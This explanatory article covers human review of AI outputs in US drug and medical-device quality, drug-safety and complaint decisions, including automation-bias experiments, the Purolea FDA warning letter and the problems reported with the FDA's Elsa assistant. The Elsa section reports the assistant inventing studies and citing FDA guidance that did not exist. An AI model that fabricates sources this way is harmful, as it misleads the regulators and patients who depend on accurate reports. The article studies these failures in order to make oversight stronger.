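# Human review of AI outputs in drug and medical-device quality and safety decisions

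## Who decides in regulated drug and device work, and where AI comes in

Companies that make medicines and medical devices must follow rules on how certain decisions are made and who makes them. A drug factory cannot ship a batch until its quality department has approved the records. A drug company must decide within days whether a patient's reported reaction has to go to the authorities, and a device maker must do much the same with complaints. Firms have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in the work that leads up to these decisions. The software extracts facts from documents, sorts cases, drafts text or inspects products, and a member of staff, the reviewer, then accepts, changes or rejects the output. The firm and its staff remain legally responsible.

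The rules described here are American, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces them. Other countries set their own criteria and deadlines.

### Releasing a batch and closing a deviation

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the binding set of quality rules for making medicines. In the eCFR, the continuously updated online text of US federal regulations, *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit (quality unit) with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished material and finished drugs. That authority also covers products that another company makes for the manufacturer under contract, and every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

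The decision to release a batch rests largely on records. The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records before the firm releases the batch. The firm must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, such as a yield outside the set limits, and any batch that fails a specification. It must also look at other batches that may share the fault, and record its conclusions and follow-up. The industry calls such a departure a deviation, and closing one means accepting that the investigation is complete and its explanation sound.

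The section sets no deadline for the quality unit's approval, and the batch stays in the warehouse until the unit gives it. The firm therefore loses money when the review is slow, but a careless review can put a defective medicine on the market.

Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2026), in *The Role of Humans in the AI Age*, describe two uses of AI around this work. The first is the visual inspection of finished products, above all injectables, for cracked or scratched containers, particles in the solution and wrong filling levels. Machine learning can help distinguish true defects from optical effects, such as those caused by a viscous liquid, so that manufacturers discard fewer good units. The second is drafting the requirements, specifications and test scripts for validation, which shows that a computerised system does its job. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, may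 produce in minutes a draft package that used to take weeks. People then check and refine the drafts, although the binding rules do not directly cover most of these documents.

The AI does not approve a batch in either case. Its output becomes part of the material the quality unit relies on, and by the time someone signs for release, a wrong inspection result may look like any other entry in the batch record.

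### Judging whether a case report is serious

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines, during and after testing. Its basic unit is the case report (formally, the individual case safety report), which describes a suspected adverse reaction in one patient. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) is a consensus report by regulators, companies and academics under the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). It lists the steps a case report goes through in an organisation: collection, triage, data entry, quality review, medical assessment, and then transmission to other databases, including those of the authorities.

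Somewhere on that path the drug-safety staff must decide whether the case is serious. In everyday speech the word means severe, but in law it depends on what happened to the patient. Under the eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a case is serious if the event, at any dose, results in one of the following:

- death;
- a life-threatening event, meaning that in the view of the first reporter the patient was at immediate risk of death from the event as it occurred;
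- admission to hospital, or a longer stay for a patient already there;
- a persistent or significant disability or incapacity;
- a congenital anomaly or birth defect.

An important medical event that leads to none of these may still count as serious if, on appropriate medical judgement, it may endanger the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes. The regulation's examples are an allergic bronchospasm that needs intensive treatment at home or in an emergency room, convulsions without a hospital stay, and the development of drug dependency. This last criterion makes the classification hard to automate because it requires a judgement about what might have followed, whereas a hospital admission is usually stated in the text.

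Staff must also ask whether the reaction is unexpected, meaning that it is not in the drug's current labelling or is more severe or more specific than what is listed there. For example, death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. The company that holds the drug's approval must report each serious and unexpected case to the FDA as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after first receiving the information. It must include other cases in periodic reports, which are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. If the company fails to keep the records or make the reports, the FDA may withdraw the approval, ending sales of the drug.

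AI has gone further here than in the other two kinds of decision, at least in what organisations have published. The concept note on the page of CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* attributes the push for AI partly to the unprecedented number of case reports that arrived during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns. The tools that CIOMS lists as in routine use include software that assigns standard codes to drug names in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, and software that finds duplicate reports in VigiBase and the FDA's database. The Swedish Medical Products Agency and some pharmaceutical companies use automated triage, which sorts incoming reports for attention. Other systems extract details from case narratives into structured fields, translate reports, or turn structured data back into narratives. Developers have also started trying language models for drafting follow-up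 letters to people who reported cases. Much of this work remains experimental. It is harder to know which tools companies use, because many probably buy them from vendors who have not described them publicly.

In case intake, according to Stockton and colleagues, the usual arrangement is that a language model extracts the information and a person verifies it.

### Judging whether a device complaint must be reported

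Complaints about medical devices range from torn packages to deaths, and complaint staff have to pick out the ones that must legally be reported. The rule, as published by FindLaw, requires a manufacturer to report within 30 calendar days of becoming aware of information, from any source, which reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies when the device has malfunctioned and a recurrence, in that device or a similar one, would probably cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Staff must therefore judge what a recurrence would probably do, even if the original malfunction harmed nobody.

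A shorter limit of five work days applies under the eCFR's *§ 803.53* in some circumstances, including when the manufacturer learns that a reportable event calls for remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The FDA explains in its guidance on device reporting that a health professional's statement no longer makes an event reportable by itself. The manufacturer has to determine whether the event meets the criteria.

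The eCFR's rule on event files requires a firm to keep records of its deliberations about whether an event was reportable, even if it decides not to report. Under the eCFR's *§ 820.35 Control of records*, the manufacturer also keeps records of how it reviewed, evaluated and investigated complaints that a device, its labelling or its packaging might not meet specifications.

A complaint file is free text from users, nurses and sales staff, much like a case report, and AI can help with it in the same ways: a tool can extract the device model and what happened to the patient, propose a category, or rank the queue by apparent urgency. The medical-device example in Stockton and colleagues is software that helps a radiologist read images, with the radiologist making the final assessment, so it offers little evidence about complaint handling. The malfunction test is probably harder to automate than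 the injury test, because the answer depends on how the device works and may not be in the complaint.

### Automation bias and the errors that come from it

All of these arrangements depend on a reviewer who notices when the software is wrong. Doubts about whether people do this predate present-day AI and come from aviation. By the mid-1990s, flight computers were flying the aircraft, calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center considered how such aids affect their users' decisions. In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated scenarios with built-in opportunities for automation-related mistakes.

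They call this problem automation bias, the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People use the output in place of their own search and judgement. Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA on four years of this research, distinguishes two resulting errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated instruction or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information.

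One of Skitka's experiments shows how the two can arise even when people have the information to avoid them. Eighty undergraduates flew a desktop flight simulation and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and other instruments never did. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. One student never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

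Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, and the errors it caused occurred when the aid itself was wrong. A firm that measured only total accuracy would see the gain and overlook these new errors. The students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. They were earning course credit on a task that lasted little more than an hour, so the numbers cannot be applied to a quality unit or a drug-safety department. Later research has had to test whether the pattern holds in other settings.

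*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), describes how people also tend to rely too little on automation, even where more reliance would improve the result. In a review task, this under-reliance, which the literature often calls disuse, means rejecting or changing a correct output. CIOMS warns drug-safety staff about both over- and under-reliance, urging them to challenge the system based on their experience but also to stay open to the possibility that a surprising output is correct.

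### Three forms of human oversight

How much a reviewer can catch depends on where in the process they are involved. CIOMS uses three terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. With a human-in-the-loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human-on-the-loop, the system acts by itself, and people help design it and then monitor or sample its work. Human-in-command means that people control the whole undertaking, including whether and in which situations to use the system, how much discretion to leave to staff, and whether staff can override it.

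A single system can involve all three. For example, managers decide to build a tool for case reports (in command), drug-safety experts help assemble the reference cases for testing it and later check samples of its output (on the loop), and a reviewer confirms each of its proposals day to day (in the loop). CIOMS acknowledges that the boundaries vary between sources. In its own executive summary, it uses "human-on-the-loop" for a system that returns a result for a human to check, which also describes quite a few arrangements that others call in-the-loop. For someone judging a firm's set-up, the label matters less than whether a person looks at every output before it takes effect.

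### A worked example: serious or non-serious

Suppose a drug company installs a tool that reads each incoming case report and proposes "serious" or "non-serious". A drug safety reviewer sees the proposal next to the source document and confirms or changes it. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement because nothing goes forward until the reviewer has acted. In a 2023 discussion paper summarised by CIOMS, the FDA named determining the seriousness of case reports as a potential use of AI.

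| What the case really is | What the tool proposes | If the reviewer confirms | If the reviewer changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Serious | Correct | Under-reliance; the case may miss its deadline |
| Serious | Non-serious | Commission error; the case may miss its deadline | Error caught |
| Non-serious | Serious | Commission error; needless urgent work | Error caught |
| Non-serious | Non-serious | Correct | Under-reliance; needless urgent work |

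Suppose the tool also highlights passages that bear on seriousness, and a nurse's letter mentions a two-night hospital stay on its third page. If the tool leaves that passage unmarked and the reviewer reads only what is marked, the reviewer has made an omission error. If the tool then proposes "non-serious" and the reviewer confirms it, the omission has led to a commission error. Because one oversight can produce both errors, anyone who counts errors has to decide beforehand how to record it.

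The two wrong proposals have very different consequences. A non-serious case accepted as serious takes up staff time and may lead to an unnecessary alert to the FDA. When a serious case is accepted as non-serious, the timing hardly changes if the reaction is already on the label, because serious but expected cases go into the periodic report anyway. If the reaction is unexpected, the case misses the 15-day alert and waits for the periodic report. Under the schedule in the eCFR, the company has 30 days after the end of a quarter to submit that report, so a case that arrives on the first day of the quarter may reach the FDA about four months later. Once the drug is on annual reporting, the company has 60 days after the anniversary of approval, so the wait can be about fourteen months. A foreign case may not reach the FDA at all, since foreign marketing experience is exempt from periodic reporting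 apart from information on the 15-day alerts. The company also loses the prompt to investigate, because the duty to investigate promptly and send follow-up reports within 15 days applies to alert cases.

In most single cases, such a delay would probably not affect other patients. But when a case is an early sign of an unknown harm from a widely used drug, which is rare, late detection may have dramatic consequences for public health, as CIOMS points out. If a seriousness algorithm is found to miss serious cases, CIOMS suggests, as one remedy, that people review every case it has classed as non-serious until someone has understood and dealt with the fault. This can start only after someone has noticed the missed cases, and in the arrangement described here, the reviewer is the person in a position to do so.

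## How over-reliance shows in manufacturing, drug-safety and complaint work

Public accounts of over-reliance on AI in this kind of work are rare. The fullest is *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter in which the FDA cites a drug manufacturer for using AI to write its quality documents without adequately reviewing them. A warning letter notifies a firm of significant violations and lets it correct them before the FDA takes further action, such as seizing products. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counts it as the fourth such letter to mention AI. It appears to be the first to deal explicitly with AI in drug manufacturing, according to BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*.

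### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected the site from 28 to 30 October 2025, and FDA issued the letter on 2 April 2026. The owner told the investigators that she had used AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with some independence) to help the firm comply with FDA rules. She used them to create specifications, which set the limits a product or ingredient must meet; procedures, which tell staff how to do the work; and master production or control records, the templates from which a factory prepares the record of each batch. A mistake in a master record can recur in every batch.

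The investigators also found that the firm had distributed its drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. When they told the owner, she said that she had not known about the legal requirement and that the AI agent, in the letter's paraphrase, "never told you it was required".

The FDA cited two rules. The first, 21 CFR 211.22(c) (eCFR), makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The FDA reads it to mean that a firm using AI to create these documents must check that they are accurate and comply with GMP. In its letter, the FDA did not point to a wrong sentence in any of Purolea's documents. Under its reading it did not have to, because a firm that adopts a draft without checking it breaks the rule even if the draft is correct.

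The FDA cited the second rule, 21 CFR 211.100, for the missing validation. As reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Written procedures; deviations*, it requires written procedures for production and process control, designed to assure that drugs have the identity, strength, quality and purity claimed for them. The departments concerned must draft, review and approve these procedures, and the quality unit must then review and approve them. The section doesn't use the words "process validation", but the FDA evidently treats validation as part of what it takes to "assure" quality, as an experienced quality manager would know.

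*When AI Isn't Enough*, an article in the trade magazine Tablets & Capsules, suggests that the AI-generated documents were probably high-level summaries of the regulations, without the detail needed for compliance. This may explain the gap, since a tool that paraphrased § 211.100 could produce a fluent procedure that never mentioned validation. This is a guess, because the letter does not reproduce the drafts.

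By the owner's account, she overlooked the duty to validate because the software had not flagged it, which makes the missing validation an omission error. There may also have been commission errors, but the letter describes the documents in too little detail to tell.

Purolea had stopped production by the time the FDA wrote to the company. If it resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendation" from an AI agent. That wording covers more than procedures and specifications, and would seem to include a chatbot's answer to a question about the rules. The FDA based the requirement on the existing statute and the same two regulations.

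Having a person clear the AI's output would have achieved little at Purolea if that person had known no more than the owner did. The FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation and check the corrections before the firm tries to resolve its compliance status.

### What the Purolea case does not show

The investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas of the building. The docking bay door, when open, exposed manufacturing directly to the outdoors. The firm released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms and trusted its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable. Its quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA does not link any of these failures to AI, and this small firm would probably have been in serious trouble even if it had not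 used AI.

Commentators disagree about what went wrong. In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a blog post for an association of pharmaceutical engineers, Hubmayr blames automation bias, arguing that people scrutinise a document less when it looks complete and professional, and that they cannot tell from a clean procedure what is missing from it. James Boiani, a lawyer, told BioSpace that he considers the letter a traditional enforcement action with AI heavily involved, but he traces the problems to replacing people with software. Another lawyer, Kalie Richardson, gave a simpler explanation in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), saying that nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to recognise that the output was wrong.

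Richardson's explanation fits the letter best. Purolea's owner said she did not know about the requirement, so she could not have checked the AI's output against it, whereas the students in Skitka's flight experiment had reliable gauges to check. Boiani's explanation assumes that the software replaced competent people at the firm, and the letter mentions none. The owner was also answering to inspectors and may have found it convenient to blame the software.

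The case shows what the FDA will cite, but it is weak evidence of how a trained quality unit behaves. A competent quality manager might have spotted the missing validation within minutes, or skimmed a tidy draft and signed it.

### Elsa, the FDA's own assistant

Better-qualified people at the FDA have had similar problems. In June 2025, the agency launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) says Elsa's intended uses included summarising adverse events, comparing drug labels and reviewing plans for clinical trials.

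The first reports on Elsa were mixed. In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, Al-Faruque (2025) reports that two senior officials said Elsa, whose knowledge ended in April 2024, gave outdated answers when they asked who the commissioner and chief counsel were. An employee who assesses companies' submissions uploaded test reports, asked questions about them, compared them with technical standards and then checked the answers, finding only two minor mistakes.

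In July 2025 CNN reported more serious faults. Mad in America's *FDA's Artificial Intelligence is Supposed to Revolutionize Drug Approvals* reprints the opening of the story, which draws on six anonymous current and former officials. They found Elsa useful for meeting notes and email templates. But according to three current employees and documents CNN had seen, it had also invented studies or misrepresented real research. One employee said that anything staff had no time to double-check was unreliable. Another, whom Futurism quotes from the same report, complained of wasting a lot of extra time on the "heightened vigilance" the tool demanded.

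About a week later, NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'* reported an FDA employee's account of a related fault. Elsa had cited FDA guidance documents that did not exist, believably enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for them. The employee stopped using Elsa to draft company letters that cited guidance.

The official replies are not very consistent. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, said that CNN had mischaracterised information and taken it out of context. It dismissed the sources as disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version of Elsa, although CNN had attributed the claim about invented studies to current employees. A department spokesperson told NOTUS in writing that language models "inherently hallucinate", or make things up, and that the FDA had therefore introduced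 guardrails, disclaimers and training. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff used Elsa voluntarily. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, conceded that Elsa could hallucinate and said that more detailed questions would reduce the problem.

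The FDA has changed Elsa a great deal since these reports. It moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, according to Athni, and in May 2026 it released version 4.0 and began connecting it to the agency's own data. The 2025 complaints therefore don't show how often Elsa is wrong now. The FDA said at the release that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation", but it gave no figures on what they find. Such figures matter because AI use is widespread at the agency. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* reports that, a month before the release, the health secretary told Congress that more than 90 per cent of the FDA's reviewers were using AI tools.

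None of these accounts identifies a decision on a drug or device that went wrong because of Elsa. The employees who spoke to reporters had caught the errors, so their stories show how convincing an invented reference can be and how much work it takes to check one. The stories don't show how many errors got through, because someone who never noticed a false citation would have had nothing to report.

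### Documented and hypothetical cases

There appears to be no documented public case of company staff accepting a wrong AI output when handling case reports or device complaints. That is only weak evidence that it rarely happens. At Purolea, investigators could ask about the documents, and the owner volunteered that AI had produced them. But a serious case misfiled as non-serious looks like any other non-serious case, and even if an auditor finds it, the file may not show whether the mistake began with the software or the person.

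The examples from drug safety and complaint handling below are therefore hypothetical. Those from manufacturing are too, except where they refer to Purolea.

### Accepting a wrong classification

A reviewer who relies too heavily on AI may confirm a category that the source material contradicts. In a factory, an inspection system might classify a glass particle in a vial as an air bubble, and the inspector might agree after a quick look. In drug safety, a reviewer might accept the AI's classification of a serious case as non-serious.

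Over-reliance can be subtler in complaint handling. Suppose a nurse writes that an infusion pump's alarm stayed silent when the line became blocked. She noticed in time and changed the pump, and the patient was not harmed. The tool proposes "no injury, not reportable". There was no injury, but whether a malfunction is reportable depends on what could happen if it recurred, and the next nurse might be out of the room. A reviewer who checks only whether the patient was hurt will find that the tool was right about that and may accept the whole proposal.

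If the reviewer's written reason repeats the tool's wording and mentions nothing from the complaint itself, the reviewer may not have read the complaint. This is only a hint, because a hurried reviewer who did read it might write the same thing.

### Not looking for what the tool left out

Purolea's missing validation is the documented example. Reading the AI's drafts more carefully would not necessarily have exposed it, because a draft can leave out something necessary even when every sentence in it is correct. To notice an omission, the reviewer needs some independent idea of what a complete document contains, from experience, a checklist or the source.

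In drug safety, suppose a patient develops a rash that fades when she stops taking a drug and returns when she takes it again. The return of the rash is important evidence that the drug caused it. If an AI-written summary leaves out the second episode, the rest of the summary may be accurate, but a medical assessor who reads only the summary will judge the case without that evidence. Likewise, a customer may complain in one email about torn packaging and an overheating battery, and the AI tool may extract only the packaging complaint. The reviewer can confirm every field on the screen and still miss the overheating battery.

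### Using a tool outside its tested purpose

A tool that works well on one task may fail on another that looks similar to the user. Early reports about Elsa, from only a handful of people, illustrate this. The employee who asked about uploaded test reports found few mistakes, and suspected that colleagues saw more because they relied on the model's training data instead of uploaded documents. A manager who had heard only about the test reports might have concluded that Elsa would also cite guidance reliably.

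Reviewers may also rely too much on AI for one task because it was accurate at another. FDA officials reported that AI-assisted redaction of confidential business information from documents due for public release was 98 per cent accurate, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. That figure does not measure how well an AI tool summarises adverse events.

The head of a regulatory software company told BioSpace that manufacturers use both general consumer AI products and AI designed for technical documentation. Richardson guesses that Purolea used a commercial off-the-shelf tool; the FDA blacked out what appears to be the tool's name. Vernessa Pollard, another lawyer, says in the same article that the FDA expects firms to validate AI software for each GMP use.

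In drug safety, a company might test a seriousness tool on doctors' reports and later apply it to patients' messages, in which patients write "they kept me in overnight" instead of "hospitalised". A complaint department might keep using its tool when the firm launches a new pump with a fault that no earlier model had. Because the screen looks the same, reviewers may go on trusting the tool based on results that no longer apply. Often someone else decided to extend the tool's use, and the reviewers may not know that anything has changed.

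### Approving in bulk under a deadline

Suppose a drug safety reviewer has 120 AI proposals to confirm in an eight-hour day. That leaves four minutes for each, with no breaks, and reading a long hospital letter can take most of that time. As the 15-day limit for the oldest cases approaches, the reviewer selects everything marked "non-serious" and confirms it with one click. The system then records 120 human decisions. A complaint department working against its 30-day limit could produce a similar record.

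Commercial pressure can have the same effect on batch release. A reviewer who approves a block of batches in a few seconds has signed for them without doing the record review that the eCFR requires. Purolea's quality unit released batches without reviewing their records, though the FDA does not say that time pressure or AI contributed.

The reviewer in this situation may know what a wrong proposal looks like but have no time to find it. Athni raises the same worry about the FDA, which lost about 3,500 employees in April 2025 before the government began rehiring some of them. Such sudden cuts could leave too few people to verify Elsa's output, though he does not report that this has happened.

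A firm may have good reasons to accept some outputs while checking only a sample of them. It is then running a human-on-the-loop system and should document it as one. Bulk approval is a failure when the firm records that a person considered each case.

### Rejecting a right output

Under-reliance, or rejecting a correct output, can do as much damage as accepting a wrong one. For example, a tool might correctly propose "serious" for a patient who had convulsions at home and never went to hospital, and a reviewer who assumes that serious cases involve a hospital stay might change it to "non-serious". The regulation lists such convulsions as an example of a serious event, so the case may miss its 15-day deadline. In complaint handling, a reviewer who has seen many false alarms might downgrade a correctly flagged malfunction because nobody was hurt. In a factory, an inspector might discard a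 good vial that the system had correctly passed, because a swirl in a thick liquid looked like a particle.

Distrust is often reasonable at first. The FDA employee who stopped using Elsa for letters that cite guidance had good reason to, because it had made up documents. That distrust would become under-reliance if the employee then rejected accurate answers about uploaded reports, or judged a later version by the first version's mistakes.

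Supervisors may find this failure harder to recognise than the others, because changing an output looks like diligence. In the log, the reviewer who downgraded the convulsions case appears to have been paying attention. Supervisors can tell that the tool's output was correct only by checking it against the source document and the regulation.

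## How often people follow wrong AI advice

Inspections and news reports cannot show how often people accept wrong AI outputs, so researchers measure this in experiments. They give people a task and advice from an AI tool, or from something presented as one, and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that people correct, and the false-override rate is the share of right outputs that they wrongly change.

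The participants in the experiments described here were doctors, pharmacists, trainees and students. None of the experiments tested batch release, case report assessment or complaint handling.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The newest experiment suggests that how often reviewers follow wrong AI advice depends largely on how well they know the task. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) 15 written descriptions of breast scans. The residents graded each case and recommended what to do next, from routine screening to a biopsy. Every description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The researchers prepared two versions of each case, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from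 it, and each resident saw only one.

Ten of the residents, all in their first three years of training, recommended the right step in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was sensible and 45.3 per cent when it was wrong. The other ten were further along in training and had all completed a rotation in breast radiology. Their accuracy barely changed, from 90.7 per cent with sensible estimates to 89.3 per cent with wrong ones. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3 for the junior residents.

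When the patient had cancer, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent, but these figures are based on only 25 decisions each, of which 23 and 12 were right. About half of all the tool's estimates were wrong, some of them wildly, so a resident who knew the subject soon had good reason to distrust them. The senior residents might do less well with a tool that makes only one subtle mistake a month.

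In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosing autism in children were right 62.5 per cent of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 per cent when it did not. They tended to feel more confident with the tool switched on, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their confidence was unrelated to whether the tool was right.

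A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to have access to the unmodified recommendations and the other 22 to have access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians marked the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

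The group given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and the group given partly faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole gap in leading diagnoses came from the three cases with faulty advice, where it would have been about 29 points. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

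The trial cannot show that the course was useless, because all the participants had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points this out. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly, or much worse.

Two members of the same team, Sheikh and Alizai, also worked on a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. The preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports that physicians scored 7.6 points higher when the screen also showed cues about how accurate the recommendations were likely to be. The estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points), but it suggests that the tendency to follow wrong advice can be reduced.

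The losses were smaller in radiography. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted images before seeing the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both groups.

### Pharmacists checking filled bottles

The task most like a factory's visual inspection is a pharmacist's check, before handing over a medicine, that the tablets in the bottle are the ones prescribed. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 licensed US pharmacists did this check on screen, comparing 200 pictures of filled bottles with reference pictures. For 100 of the filled bottles, an AI tool indicated whether the two pictures matched. It flagged 16 correctly filled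 bottles as mismatches and passed two misfilled ones.

When the tool wrongly flagged correctly filled bottles, the pharmacists usually accepted them anyway. They accepted 81.2 per cent of these bottles with a plain version of the tool and 86.2 per cent with a version that also showed the model's certainty. Without AI, they accepted 94.6 per cent of correctly filled bottles, so the false flags did lead them to reject some good bottles.

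The two misfilled bottles that the tool passed matter more, since these are the errors that reach a patient. Pharmacists rejected them 76.7 per cent of the time with the plain version and 83.3 per cent with the other. Without AI, they rejected 81.2 per cent of misfilled bottles. Fifteen pharmacists used each version and each saw two such bottles, so the higher rate represents 25 correct decisions out of 30 rather than 23. That difference is too small to be a basis for choosing between the versions.

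The comparison with unaided work also has a weakness. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, which describes the same checking task, reports that the unaided and aided trials used different medicines. The pictures the AI got wrong may have been harder for everybody.

### The mammography experiment

Sánchez considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias among clinicians. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were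 wrong.

Inexperienced readers graded 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. More experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group graded more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

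The senior residents, by contrast, ignored wrong risk estimates. Differences between the tasks may explain the different results. The residents were given written descriptions of the findings, whereas the radiologists had to judge the images themselves, and a grade that is off by one step can look plausible when the image is ambiguous. The run of ten correct suggestions may also have made the radiologists more likely to trust the wrong ones.

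Some of the effect may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. A reviewer who checks a colleague's draft may therefore make the same mistake.

### False alarms and silence in electronic prescribing

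Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, counted omission and commission errors separately on a task that clearly resembles drug-safety work, reading a patient's history and deciding whether a medicine is dangerous. In a simulated system, 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees each prescribed for nine invented patients. Every patient's list included one medicine that was plainly unsafe for that patient.

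Three of the nine scenarios came with correct alerts. Three had no alerts, and the students knew that nothing was checking their work. In the other three, the system failed to warn about the unsafe medicine and raised an alert about a safe one.

Without alerts, the students missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1 per cent of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8.3 per cent. When the system stayed silent about the danger, the students missed it 77.8 per cent of the time, and these are the omission errors. They also made commission errors: in 64.3 per cent of scenarios with a false alert they left out the safe medicine, compared with 7.4 per cent when there were no alerts. (The paper's abstract reports such changes as percentages, but they are differences in percentage points.)

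The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they "should always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference". The students could open that reference directly from each alert. This result gives firms reason to doubt that a written procedure telling staff to verify AI outputs is enough.

The omission figure needs to be treated with some care for two reasons. First, the false alert and the missing one occurred in the same scenario, so the false alert may have drawn attention away from the real danger, and a missing alert alone might have misled fewer students. Second, the students were weak to begin with. More than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and as a group they missed about half of the dangers when they worked alone.

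An AI's failure to flag a problem can mislead qualified people as well. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI marks on the images. On the cases that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. This study is also small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of errors. But the setup closely resembles using a tool that highlights passages of a case report.

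### Why the results differ so much

The table puts the experiments on one scale, the share of decisions that people got right.

| Experiment | Participants | What the tool got wrong | Right decisions despite the error | Right decisions in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
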